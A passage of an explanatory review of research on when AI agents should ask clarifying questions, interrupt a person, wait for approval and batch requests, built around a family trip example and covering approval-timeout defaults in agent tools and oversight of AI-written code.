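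C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN is the cost of failing to help, and p_need is the probability that the person needs help. If the person certainly needs help, the formula is the same as the one for p*. If they probably don't, the agent has to be more certain that they will accept help.

When Fu and colleagues used this formula with poorly calibrated probabilities, it did worse than a plain cut-off of 0.5. (Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, things the agent considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The cut-off caught 92% of the moments when help was welcome, compared with 72% for the formula, and raised fewer false alarms. So an agent with unreliable probabilities may be better off with a simple cut-off. The full system, with further training and some extra reasoning in borderline cases, did much better than earlier agents.

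Dong and colleagues' results suggest the same problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a high penalty of 0.20 per question, their agent scored −0.96 in the guessing games, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Their agent asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so with accurate probabilities it shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks. It must have overestimated how much it would learn.

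The utilities are even harder to check. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, so a fifth interruption counts no more than the first, and they acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort is an open problem. Letting users set their own utilities, as LookOut did, may not solve this. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers put a higher price on bets that they had just turned down, and a parent who has to rate an unwanted question from 0 to 1 might be no more consistent. It is probably easier to ask users something concrete, such as "should I check with you before spending more than €200?", and calculate a threshold from the answer.

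### A goal that may not exist yet

All of these methods infer a goal that the person already has, which is their most serious limitation for the Lisbon trip. Horvitz assumes that the parent either wants the booking or doesn't. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give each simulated user a hidden intent that never changes. In the flight test by Dong and colleagues, the prompt for some of the rival methods has the user say, "My preferences are fixed; infer them and choose."

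The formulas don't distinguish between a preference someone hasn't stated and one they haven't formed. At a probability of 0.5, the agent should ask in either case by these formulas, even if the parent can only guess.

The method of Suri and colleagues would have particular trouble when people change their minds, because each answer can only rule out values. If the parent says "the second week" on Monday and "the first" on Wednesday, no week is left. The penalty for repeated questions would also discourage the agent from checking the dates again when it should, after the football camp publishes its schedule.

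Asking is less useful when the parent's answer may not match what they will want later. Suppose p is 0.5, and what the parent says on Monday matches what they will want on Thursday only three times in four. A "yes" then raises p to 0.75, where booking is worth 0.75, and a "no" lowers it to 0.25, where holding back is worth 0.85. The average is 0.8, so the question adds 0.1 to the 0.7 from holding back, instead of the 0.3 it would add if the answer always matched. After the 0.15 penalty for asking, the parent is left with 0.65, which is worse than holding back.

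On Thursday, after the phone call to the grandmother, the parent would give a reliable answer to the same question. If the fare rises by an amount worth 0.05 before then, asking on Thursday is worth 1 − 0.15 − 0.05, or 0.8, which is more than asking on Monday or doing nothing. But the agent can consider this option only if its designer has included "ask later" among the choices. It would also need to estimate when the parent will know and how much less the question will be worth by then.

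## At what point in a task should the agent ask?

Once an agent is unsure enough to justify a question, it still has to decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value by giving agents a missing piece of information at different points in a task.

### Supplying the answer at different stages

The experiment used 84 task descriptions that each lacked something. There were four kinds of gap, which the Lisbon trip could also have:

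- Goal: what the user wants the agent to produce, such as a booking for the second week.
- Input: where to find the data, such as which family calendar lists the football camp.
- Constraint: a rule or limit, such as a total budget of €3,000.
- Context: background knowledge, such as the grandmother's trouble with stairs.

The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas supplied 36 short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany supplied 30 office tasks in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro supplied 18 repairs to real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

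Gulati and colleagues first ran each task with the full description and counted the agent's actions. If a model needed ten actions on average, "10%" meant after the first action and "50%" after the fifth. At the chosen point, a simulated user supplied the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on how well they notice missing information. For comparison, agents in some runs had the full description from the start, and in others they never got the missing information. Each model made three attempts in each condition, for about 6,000 runs.

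The scores are pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is higher than the success rate of a single attempt, which is all an agent gets when a parent lets it buy flights. If an agent succeeds one time in three and its attempts are independent, it fails all three with probability (2/3)³, or 0.30, so its pass@3 is 0.70.

The table shows the scores for goals and inputs, by when the agent received the missing information.

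| Missing information | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
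| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, while information about inputs stays useful until about 50%. The claim about goals comes from MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 10% raised the score by 0.38 over never answering, an answer at 30% raised it by 0.10, and an answer at 70% didn't help. But these figures cover only 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop between 10% and 30% amounts to five of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still helped a lot at 90%. On TheAgentCompany, agents usually failed even with the full description, so timing could hardly matter.

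They also conclude that any answer given after the midpoint is worse than no answer. Their figures support this mainly for answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the score fell to 0.25 when the answer came 90% of the way through the task, compared with 0.33 for agents that never got the information, a difference of about two combinations out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all led to better scores than no answer. Late answers are usually worth less than early ones, but the evidence that they do harm is weak.

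### Why a late answer is worth less

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much work the agent has already committed to a guess. They write the limit on an answer's value as:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If C(t) is 60%, the answer to the agent's question can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. C(t) rises early when the goal is missing, because the goal affects almost everything the agent does. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it without help.

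In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, the agents produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When a message asking for CSV came 10% of the way through the task, they used CSV from the start. When it came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished the task in the wrong format. By contrast, an agent that didn't know which table held the customer records could find it by searching the database.

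The formula explains why a late answer might be useless, but not why it might do harm. A late answer does harm only if the agent damages its work while trying to fix it. In a budget task, the user's instruction to give all figures in thousands arrived halfway through. Agents that tried to convert the finished report sometimes introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting, and scored lower than agents that never received the instruction.

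How much of the Lisbon agent's work depends on the week therefore matters more than how much work it has done. If it searches for flights in both weeks, the parent's answer stays almost as useful until the agent is about to pay. If it picks the second week and builds an itinerary around it, the answer becomes less useful from the first step.

### When agents ask on their own

In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask questions at any point. They used seven of the office tasks and warned the models in the instructions that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

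Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but this label is odd because the model asked in only about half of its sessions, and every description lacked something (though some of the gaps were harmless). They also write that no model asked within the best window, which is true for goals, but 43% falls inside their window for inputs. The windows also come mostly from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where timing made little difference. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often and slightly earlier didn't guarantee better results.

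Newer models can do much better when they ask questions before starting work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) turned 100 freelance software jobs into tasks in which an agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed only 67% after asking.

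The simulated client knew every requirement from the start, but real clients may not. Li and colleagues also found that, in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Some clients may have known the later requirements all along but not been asked about them. Still, an agent that asks all its questions at the start shouldn't assume that it has heard every requirement.

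Agents in *AM-Bench* (2026) seldom asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear. The paper recommends that users state before the work begins which data an agent may use and which changes need approval, but it doesn't test whether this helps.

### How long to wait for a reply

After asking, the agent has to decide what continued silence means. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied how people and models interpret silence in a simplified version of *The Mind*, a cooperative card game. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating or taking turns. Each player's only clue to the other's cards is how long the other waits.

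Suppose the last card was 20, you hold 50, and each player waits about half a second for every number between the last card and their own. You could count out 15 seconds, or you could use your partner's silence to update your estimate of their lowest card and play once you are confident enough that yours is lower. After ten seconds, for example, a partner with a card below 40 would probably have played it. Yang and colleagues call this second strategy Bayesian.

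In one experiment, 150 people played with computer partners that followed fixed strategies. With the more sophisticated partners, the Bayesian strategy described people's play best. With simpler partners, people behaved more as if they waited a fixed time. The larger AI models also tended to play in a Bayesian way, and some beat the people on both speed and accuracy.

People seemed to learn their partner's timing more consistently than GPT-6 did. With Bayesian partners that adjusted their own tempo, people's error rate fell from 14.6% in the first third of the game to 10.7% in the last, and GPT-6's fell only slightly less, from 10.0% to 7.2%. The difference was clearer with partners that simply waited in proportion to the gap. People's error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6%, while GPT-6's stayed at about 9.5%.

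A player can infer more from silence in this game than an agent can while waiting for a parent, because both players are at the table and know the rules. When models received the game as text, how long they waited seemed to depend partly on how many times the program prompted them to choose whether to keep waiting, even when it also gave them the elapsed time in seconds. An agent that waits days for a parent might therefore give up sooner if it wakes every ten minutes than if it wakes every hour. It is probably safer for ordinary software to keep the timer and wake the model only when something has changed or a deadline is near.

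### Training agents when to act

Researchers who train agents to ask have mostly studied whether an agent should ask, and less at what point in the task it should do so. Agents trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses "when" to mean roughly "whether". A model learns to ask instead of answering if, for example, a question about a company's losses doesn't specify the year.

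Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, trained an agent to time its proposals. It follows a conversation, such as one between a loan officer and a client, and proposes software actions before anyone requests them. To create the training data, another language model read each whole conversation and marked every turn at which an action would have been ready, which gave a window of acceptable moments instead of a single correct one. The agent then learned by trial and error, with rewards for both good timing and the right action.

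In customer-support conversations, training improved one version's timing score by 44%, but the share of its ready actions that didn't match the reference nearly tripled, to 11%. Ding and colleagues also found that telling untrained models to reason before acting usually made them hesitate, which worsened their timing scores by about 10%. Their score counts any proposal made before the window closes as well timed, however early. An agent that asks a parent about dates also needs to know when the window opens, perhaps once the parent has seen some prices. For irreversible actions, Ding and colleagues recommend that the agent propose and the person confirm.

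In *Learning When to Act*, Di Gioia (2026) had an agent learn how long to pause between steps. The agent predicts several possible futures and acts sooner when they diverge. In simulations, this was about 23% more efficient than acting at fixed intervals. This approach makes sense for monitoring a machine that might fail, but it could backfire with an undecided person. If the futures diverge because the parent hasn't chosen a week, checking more often won't make the choice clearer. The efficiency measure divides reward by time, so a useful evening of family discussion would lower the agent's score.

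### Finding a gap in the person's work

A parent who is writing a report may not want to think about Lisbon when it suits the agent. Psychologists have found that people divide what they see others do into units, such as folding one shirt and then the next, and mostly agree on where each unit ends. The boundary between two units is a breakpoint. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, distinguish three sizes of breakpoint in computer work. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when switching from editing code to testing it, a medium one when moving to another file, and a coarse one when leaving the program to put on music.

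Interruptions at these boundaries seem to be less disruptive. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, asked 12 people to plan routes, edit documents and sort email. They had earlier measured mental effort in such tasks from pupil size, since pupils widen with effort, and they used these measurements to pick the boundaries with the lowest and highest effort. In document editing, effort was lowest after the last correction and before saving, and highest after placing the cursor and before typing. At the chosen moment, a window covered the screen and the participant had to read a news article and pick a title for it.

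People took 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moments, 5.7 seconds at random moments and 6.7 seconds at the worst. They also rated interruptions at the best moments as less annoying, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. The best moment was usually only a few seconds away, so the system could have avoided much of the disruption by waiting for it.

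Saving a few seconds on one interruption hardly matters to a parent, although the savings may add up if agents interrupt all day. The experiment also measured how interruptions affected the work people left, not how well they chose the titles. Asking about Lisbon at a breakpoint may therefore disrupt the parent less without leading to a better answer.

Studies of AI programming assistants support interrupting people at task boundaries. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days and recorded 229 offers of help. Developers accepted them most readily at natural boundaries, such as just after submitting finished code, when they were still thinking about its quality. An offer made after they had turned down an AI edit could feel "like advertisement". *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 offers, of which 53% led to useful engagement, 12%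 disrupted people's work and 35% got no response. Task boundaries were the best time overall, but offering help at the end of every block of code produced far too many messages. An agent should probably save its questions for larger breakpoints.

However, the agent may have trouble recognising breakpoints. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), Iqbal and Bailey found that their software detected breakpoints reasonably well but was worse than they expected at telling different sizes apart. An agent on the parent's phone can also monitor much less of their day than software that tracks every window on a computer.

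### Waiting, but only up to a limit

Some people stay busy for hours, so an agent that waits for a good moment also needs a limit on how long it waits. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a rule called bounded deferral. If the person is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until they are free or a set time has passed, then delivers it.

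Researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells over three working days, using rules that 113 Microsoft employees had set for when they counted as busy. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within two minutes. The researchers also used a week of email for two people to calculate the effect of delaying alerts for up to four minutes while the person was busy. One person would have received 4 alerts while busy instead of 20, and the other none instead of 80. These figures were calculated from logs, so they don't show how people would have felt about the delay.

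Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to choose the limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the loss from delivering the message after a delay of t, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy then. The expected cost of a limit t is:

W(t) = g(t) × (c + f(t)) + the expected loss from delay if the person becomes free before t

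In the simplest case, a busy person has the same chance of becoming free in every minute. The system should then keep waiting while

f′(t) < λc

where f′(t) is how fast the loss is growing and λ is the rate at which busy people become free. In other words, waiting a little longer has to save more in expected interruptions than it loses through delay.

Suppose interrupting the parent costs the equivalent of €4, and they become free after two hours on average, so λ is 0.5 per hour and λc is €2 per hour. If delay costs a steady €1 an hour, the agent should wait until the parent is free, however long that takes, but at €5 an hour it should ask at once. If a cheap fare expires at six o'clock, the cost of delay may stay low all afternoon and then rise steeply, so the agent should usually wait and interrupt shortly before the rise. Achloptas and Horvitz add a final check for such cases, because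 waiting until the person is free can still have a lower total cost than interrupting.

### Two clocks

The best time for the task and the best time for the person can easily conflict. Suppose the Lisbon agent needs two minutes to arrange the trip and spreads its actions evenly. It completes the first 10% of the task in 12 seconds. If the parent has just become busy and stays busy for the average of 43 seconds, a question held until they are free arrives 36% of the way through the task. By that point on MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value. A parent in a two-hour meeting would get the question long after the agent had finished.

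But the agent's time is measured in actions and the parent's in minutes, so the agent can stop its own clock by pausing. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the agents kept working until the information arrived, but an agent that pauses only the steps that depend on the week can wait two hours without wasting any work. During the wait, fares may rise or the apartment may go to someone else. The function f(t) should include these losses and the effort of redoing any work that the agent chose not to pause.

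Some questions can therefore wait longer than others. The agent can leave a question about which calendar to use until the parent's next break and keep searching, because it may find the right one without help. It needs an answer about which week to plan for before it builds an itinerary around one, or at the latest before it pays. The agent might also hold small questions and send them together, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

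A harder conflict arises when the parent is free but hasn't decided. Bounded deferral was a method for delivering information to busy people, who only had to be available to receive it. A parent eating lunch alone is available in that sense but can't choose a week before consulting the grandmother.

The formula of Achloptas and Horvitz could cover this case if g(t) stood for the probability that the parent is still undecided, and c for the cost of asking too soon. Suppose it is Monday, and the phone call to the grandmother on Wednesday evening has a 90% chance of settling the dates. Asking too soon costs €15, because the parent might give an answer they later regret. If waiting costs €2 a day, asking after the call has an expected cost of €5.50 (€4 for the delay plus 10% of €15), compared with €15 for asking on Monday. If waiting costs €10 a day, asking after the call costs €21.50, so the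 agent should ask on Monday even though the answer may change.

This calculation assumes the agent raises the question only once, but it could do so twice. At a convenient moment on Monday, it could tell the parent that it will need to know which week by Thursday but doesn't need an answer yet. It could then ask on Wednesday evening, after the call. The notice would give the parent time to arrange the call, and if the parent replied right away that it had to be the second week, the agent would save two days. None of these studies tested such a notice, and it would still interrupt the parent.

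## What does waiting for approval cost, and does batching help?

Suppose that on Wednesday evening the parent chooses the second week, and the agent immediately asks for approval to pay €1,140 for the flights. By then the parent is putting the children to bed. Approval latency, the time between an agent's request and the person's answer, might be twenty minutes, or ten hours if the parent falls asleep before answering.

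### How software pauses an agent

Developers usually build such pauses with a framework (ready-made software for running agents). In LangChain's LangGraph framework, they call a function named interrupt() where the agent needs a person's input. LangGraph then saves the agent's state, passes the request to the app the person is using, and stops. When the person answers, LangGraph loads the saved state and gives the agent the answer. Depending on the developer's setup, the person can approve the action, refuse it, or edit it first.

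However, LangGraph divides the agent's work into steps called nodes, and after a pause it reruns the whole node from the beginning. If a node emails the grandmother and then asks the parent for approval, the grandmother gets the email twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

The same behaviour could lead to a worse mistake, in which the agent buys a flight the parent hasn't approved. Suppose one node searches for the cheapest flight and then asks the parent to approve it. Once the parent agrees, the search runs again and may find a different flight. The developer can prevent this by having an earlier node choose the flight and save the choice.

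Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes similar tools on the company's platform. The waitForApproval() function can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, so waiting takes little computing. When an agent writes and runs its own code, Cloudflare also reruns that code after an approval, but takes the results of completed steps from a log. Such an agent would try to buy the flight the parent approved, though the logged price may be out of date.

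### What happens if nobody answers

Designers have to decide what an agent does when nobody answers its request for approval, and their defaults differ widely. The table covers LangGraph, Cloudflare, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, AG-UI, and three coding tools. AG-UI's *Interrupts* sets out rules for passing requests between agents and apps. The coding tools are Cognition's Devin, Jules (described in Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*), and the code editor Cursor. The details for Cursor come from a support reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*.

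| Tool | Request | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Any | The agent waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Use of a sensitive tool | The agent waits until the person approves or refuses |
| Cloudflare's waitForApproval() | Any | After a time limit, such as seven days, the developer's code can refuse or ask someone else |
| AG-UI | Any | The request can expire, and a later answer produces an error |
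| Cursor | Switch to another mode, such as planning | After 15 seconds, Cursor tells the agent that the person refused |
| Devin | Plan for a task | After 30 seconds, the agent goes ahead |
| Jules | Plan for a task | If the user has left the page, a timer eventually approves the plan |

Silence can mean "not yet", "no" or "yes". Going ahead without a reply is defensible for a coding plan, since the user can usually change the code later, and Cognition lets users make Devin wait for approval. Going ahead would be a bad default for buying flights, because an agent can infer almost nothing from thirty seconds of silence.

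Treating silence as a refusal avoids an unwanted purchase but can mislead the agent. If the software reports that the parent turned down the second week, the agent may start planning for the first, even though the parent was upstairs and didn't answer. The software should instead report that nobody answered. AG-UI partly allows for this by recording abandoned requests separately from refused ones.

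An agent that waits indefinitely may never get an answer, because people forget to reply. In Cloudflare's example of an expense claim, the agent sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. In a family, the agent could ask the other parent, or let the request lapse and tell both parents that it has booked nothing.

### When the approval is out of date

While the agent waits, the fare may rise or the flight may sell out. The parent's approval is then stale, because it was for something no longer on offer. LangChain recommends that an agent recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before it changes anything.

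Suppose the parent approves the €1,140 fare on Thursday evening, a day after the request, and the agent finds that it now costs €1,260. It should ask again. But the new request can go stale too, and a slow reply makes this more likely. If fares change at random, once every 24 hours on average, the chance that the fare is still the same after L hours is:

e^(−L/24)

If the parent replies after 20 minutes, the chance that the approval still holds is 99%. If the reply takes a day, the chance is 37%, so the agent would need an average of 2.7 requests to get an approval that still holds. If every reply takes two days, it would need an average of more than seven.

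The agent can avoid most of this by asking for approval of a price range, such as "these flights, for up to €1,250". That gives the parent a little less control over the price, but the approval stays valid longer. In the Mastercard demonstration, the approval covered one exact price, which works better for a buyer who is at the screen than for one who answers a day later.

The parent's plans can change even if the fare doesn't, so an agent that can see the football camp's schedule should check that too.

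### Twelve approvals

Suppose that arranging the whole holiday takes the agent 30 minutes of work and 12 approvals, evenly spaced, with the last at the end. The parent answers each after 20 minutes, and the agent does nothing in the meantime. The total time is:

work + number of waits × length of each wait = 30 + 12 × 20 = 270 minutes

Waiting takes up 240 of those minutes. An agent that worked twice as fast would save only 15.

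Now suppose the agent prepares six requests, sends them together, and later does the same with the other six. The parent takes 25 minutes to answer each batch, perhaps because it takes 19 minutes to get to the phone and one minute to read each request. The total falls to 30 + 2 × 25, or 80 minutes.

Batching saves time mostly because the parent now goes to the phone twice instead of twelve times. A parent already at the screen who answers each request in ten seconds would add only two minutes in total, so batching would hardly help. Batching also works only if the agent can prepare later requests before it has acted on earlier ones. If it can't choose an airport transfer until it has booked the flight, the two requests can't go in the same batch.

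The comparison changes if the agent can keep working while it waits:

| | Agent stops while waiting | Agent keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate requests | 270 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 2 batches of 6 | 80 minutes | 55 minutes |

With separate requests, the agent sends the last one at minute 30 and gets the answer at minute 50. With batches, the last answer comes at minute 55. Batching now makes the task five minutes slower, but the parent still gets two interruptions instead of twelve, which is probably worth the delay. Most real tasks fall between the two columns, because while the agent waits for an answer about the flights, it can compare museums but can't buy timed tickets.

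Batching is less attractive when one answer can make other questions pointless. Suppose the agent has six questions about an apartment. The first is whether to book it, and the rest concern details such as a cot and a late check-in. There is a 40% chance that the parent rejects the apartment, in which case the agent proposes another, which the parent accepts. Ignoring the agent's own work, the averages are:

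| How the agent asks | Waiting time | Questions the parent reads |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 35 minutes | 8.4 |
| The apartment first, the details after a yes | 52 minutes | 6.4 |
| All six together, but the parent can stop after rejecting the apartment | 33 minutes | 6.4 |

Asking in two stages saves the parent two questions but adds 17 minutes of waiting. The last method does best on both questions and waiting time. The agent only has to put the deciding question first and drop the others if the answer is no. Some software makes this awkward. AG-UI, for example, requires a reply to cover every open request, so the app would have to mark the five leftover questions as cancelled when it sends the parent's refusal.

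### Experiments with batched messages

The evidence on batching is better for phone notifications than for approvals. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from 237 smartphone users in India. For a week, everyone received notifications as usual. For the next two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four randomly assigned ways: as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or not at all. Participants filled in a survey every evening and could open any app whenever they liked.

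Getting notifications in three batches a day seemed to help. People in this group rated their inattention at 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.52 for people who got notifications as usual. They rated their productivity at 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.37. (The abstract mentions both higher and lower productivity, but the results show only higher.) The batched group also reported less stress and unlocked their phones about a third less often. However, they worried more about missing important notifications, at 3.62 compared with 2.74 out of 7.

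Batching notifications hourly made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. Getting no notifications made people more anxious and didn't improve their attention. Holding an agent's questions back for an hour may therefore do little for the parent's peace of mind.

These results are weaker than they look because Fitz and colleagues left out 108 people who completed too few surveys, measured productivity only by asking participants, and compared many outcomes without correcting for chance differences. But when asked several weeks later, participants hadn't noticed the benefits, which makes it less likely that they had reported what they thought the researchers wanted.

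Later studies are less encouraging. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, followed teams at a Dutch financial firm, which encouraged some of them to check email at most three times a day for a month. Of the 112 workers selected, 53 completed the survey at the end. Those in the batching teams reported fewer interruptions and less emotional exhaustion, especially if they received a lot of email or believed that nobody expected an instant reply. The difference in exhaustion had disappeared two weeks later. By then, workers were free to return to their old habits, so it isn't clear whether the benefit wore off despite continued batching or ended because people stopped. The firm also assigned whole teams by location rather than individuals at random.

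*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) tested switching notifications off for a week in a randomised trial with 205 people. Switching them off had no effect on how often people checked their phones or how productive they felt, and it made them more afraid of missing out. This fits what Fitz and colleagues found for people who got no notifications, but the trial didn't test batching.

An unanswered approval request may stop the agent, whereas most notifications can sit unread without delaying anything. If the Lisbon agent could ask only at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, and each of the 12 approvals depended on the one before, it would send the last request on the evening of the fourth day. Approvals also require a decision, and people who see six on the screen can tap "approve all" after reading one. None of these experiments measured whether people made good decisions about what arrived in a batch.

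An agent could reduce both risks by sending anything urgent immediately and keeping payments out of the batch. The parent could then approve four museum visits with one tap but would have to look at the €1,140 for flights separately.

### How experienced users change the tempo

Many people tell the agent to stop asking for approval instead of answering every request or batching them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for approval of each action, but users could switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

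Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This removes the wait for approval, since the agent keeps working unless somebody objects.

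The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A 9% interruption rate doesn't show that anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns, or that people interrupted at the right moments.

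Of the interruptions by users, 32% added technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. When Claude stopped by itself, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation. So even a user who approves everything in advance may still have to answer questions. Claude sorted these reasons itself, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the conversations to check.

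Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but another of its findings supports it. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, a person who approves every action would mostly be reviewing actions that someone could undo.

Supervising by interruption probably suits coding better than booking holidays. A developer can stop an agent halfway through an edit and restore the earlier version, but a parent who steps in after the agent has bought non-refundable tickets can't get the money back. The agent should wait for approval before buying them, even if the parent has let it do everything else without asking.

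### Does review limit output?

Some organisations check an agent's work after it is finished, which moves the wait to the end of the task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the codebase.

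By April 2026, the average developer's monthly pull requests had risen from 21 to 44. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance. These changes didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the extra time went on waiting or discussion rather than repairs.

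The company relied less on human review, so review didn't stop output from doubling. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

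He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are crude and would miss unnoticed faults or code that had become harder to maintain. The results also come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

The steady three comments a month suggest that careful attention is harder to increase than output, and batching doesn't increase it. If the parent needs a minute to read each request properly, 12 requests take 12 minutes, whether they come one at a time or in two batches. If the agent sends 12 a day and the parent can spare only ten minutes, the backlog grows by two requests a day. The agent then has to ask for fewer approvals, for instance one for a €300 budget instead of eight for separate museum tickets and train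 fares.

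## How should several agents share one person's attention?

By Thursday the parent has one agent arranging the Lisbon trip, another getting the boiler repaired, and a third planning a child's birthday party. An agent working alone only has to decide whether its question is worth the interruption. When several agents share one person's attention, each question can also delay an answer that another agent is waiting for.

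Few people run that many agents yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, about 64% of people with personal accounts never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI's staff, only 11% kept to one, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

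People who run several agents often miss the agents' questions. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers, most of whom typically ran three agents at a time. The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. They would return to a window and find the agent stuck waiting for an answer. In a test with 16 developers, a planning tool and a dashboard that flagged waiting agents raised the rate at which developers completed short coding tasks by 63%. But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control, so knowing which agent needs attention may not make its work easier to judge.

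### How many agents can one person run?

Robotics researchers asked this about robots in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person then has to spend on it. The number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is:

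fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can direct 25 / 5, or five, agents, a number called the fan-out. If the 5 minutes become 8, the fan-out falls to 3.5. With robots, the fan-out is lower in practice because each one takes more effort as a person has to remember what more of them were doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task in *Fan-out*, the gains levelled off at about eight robots. They thought this number depended heavily on the task.

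A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can raise neglect tolerance just by slowing the robot down. If the agent takes 40 minutes over the same work, the fan-out rises to nine, but nine slow agents finish no more work per hour than five fast ones.

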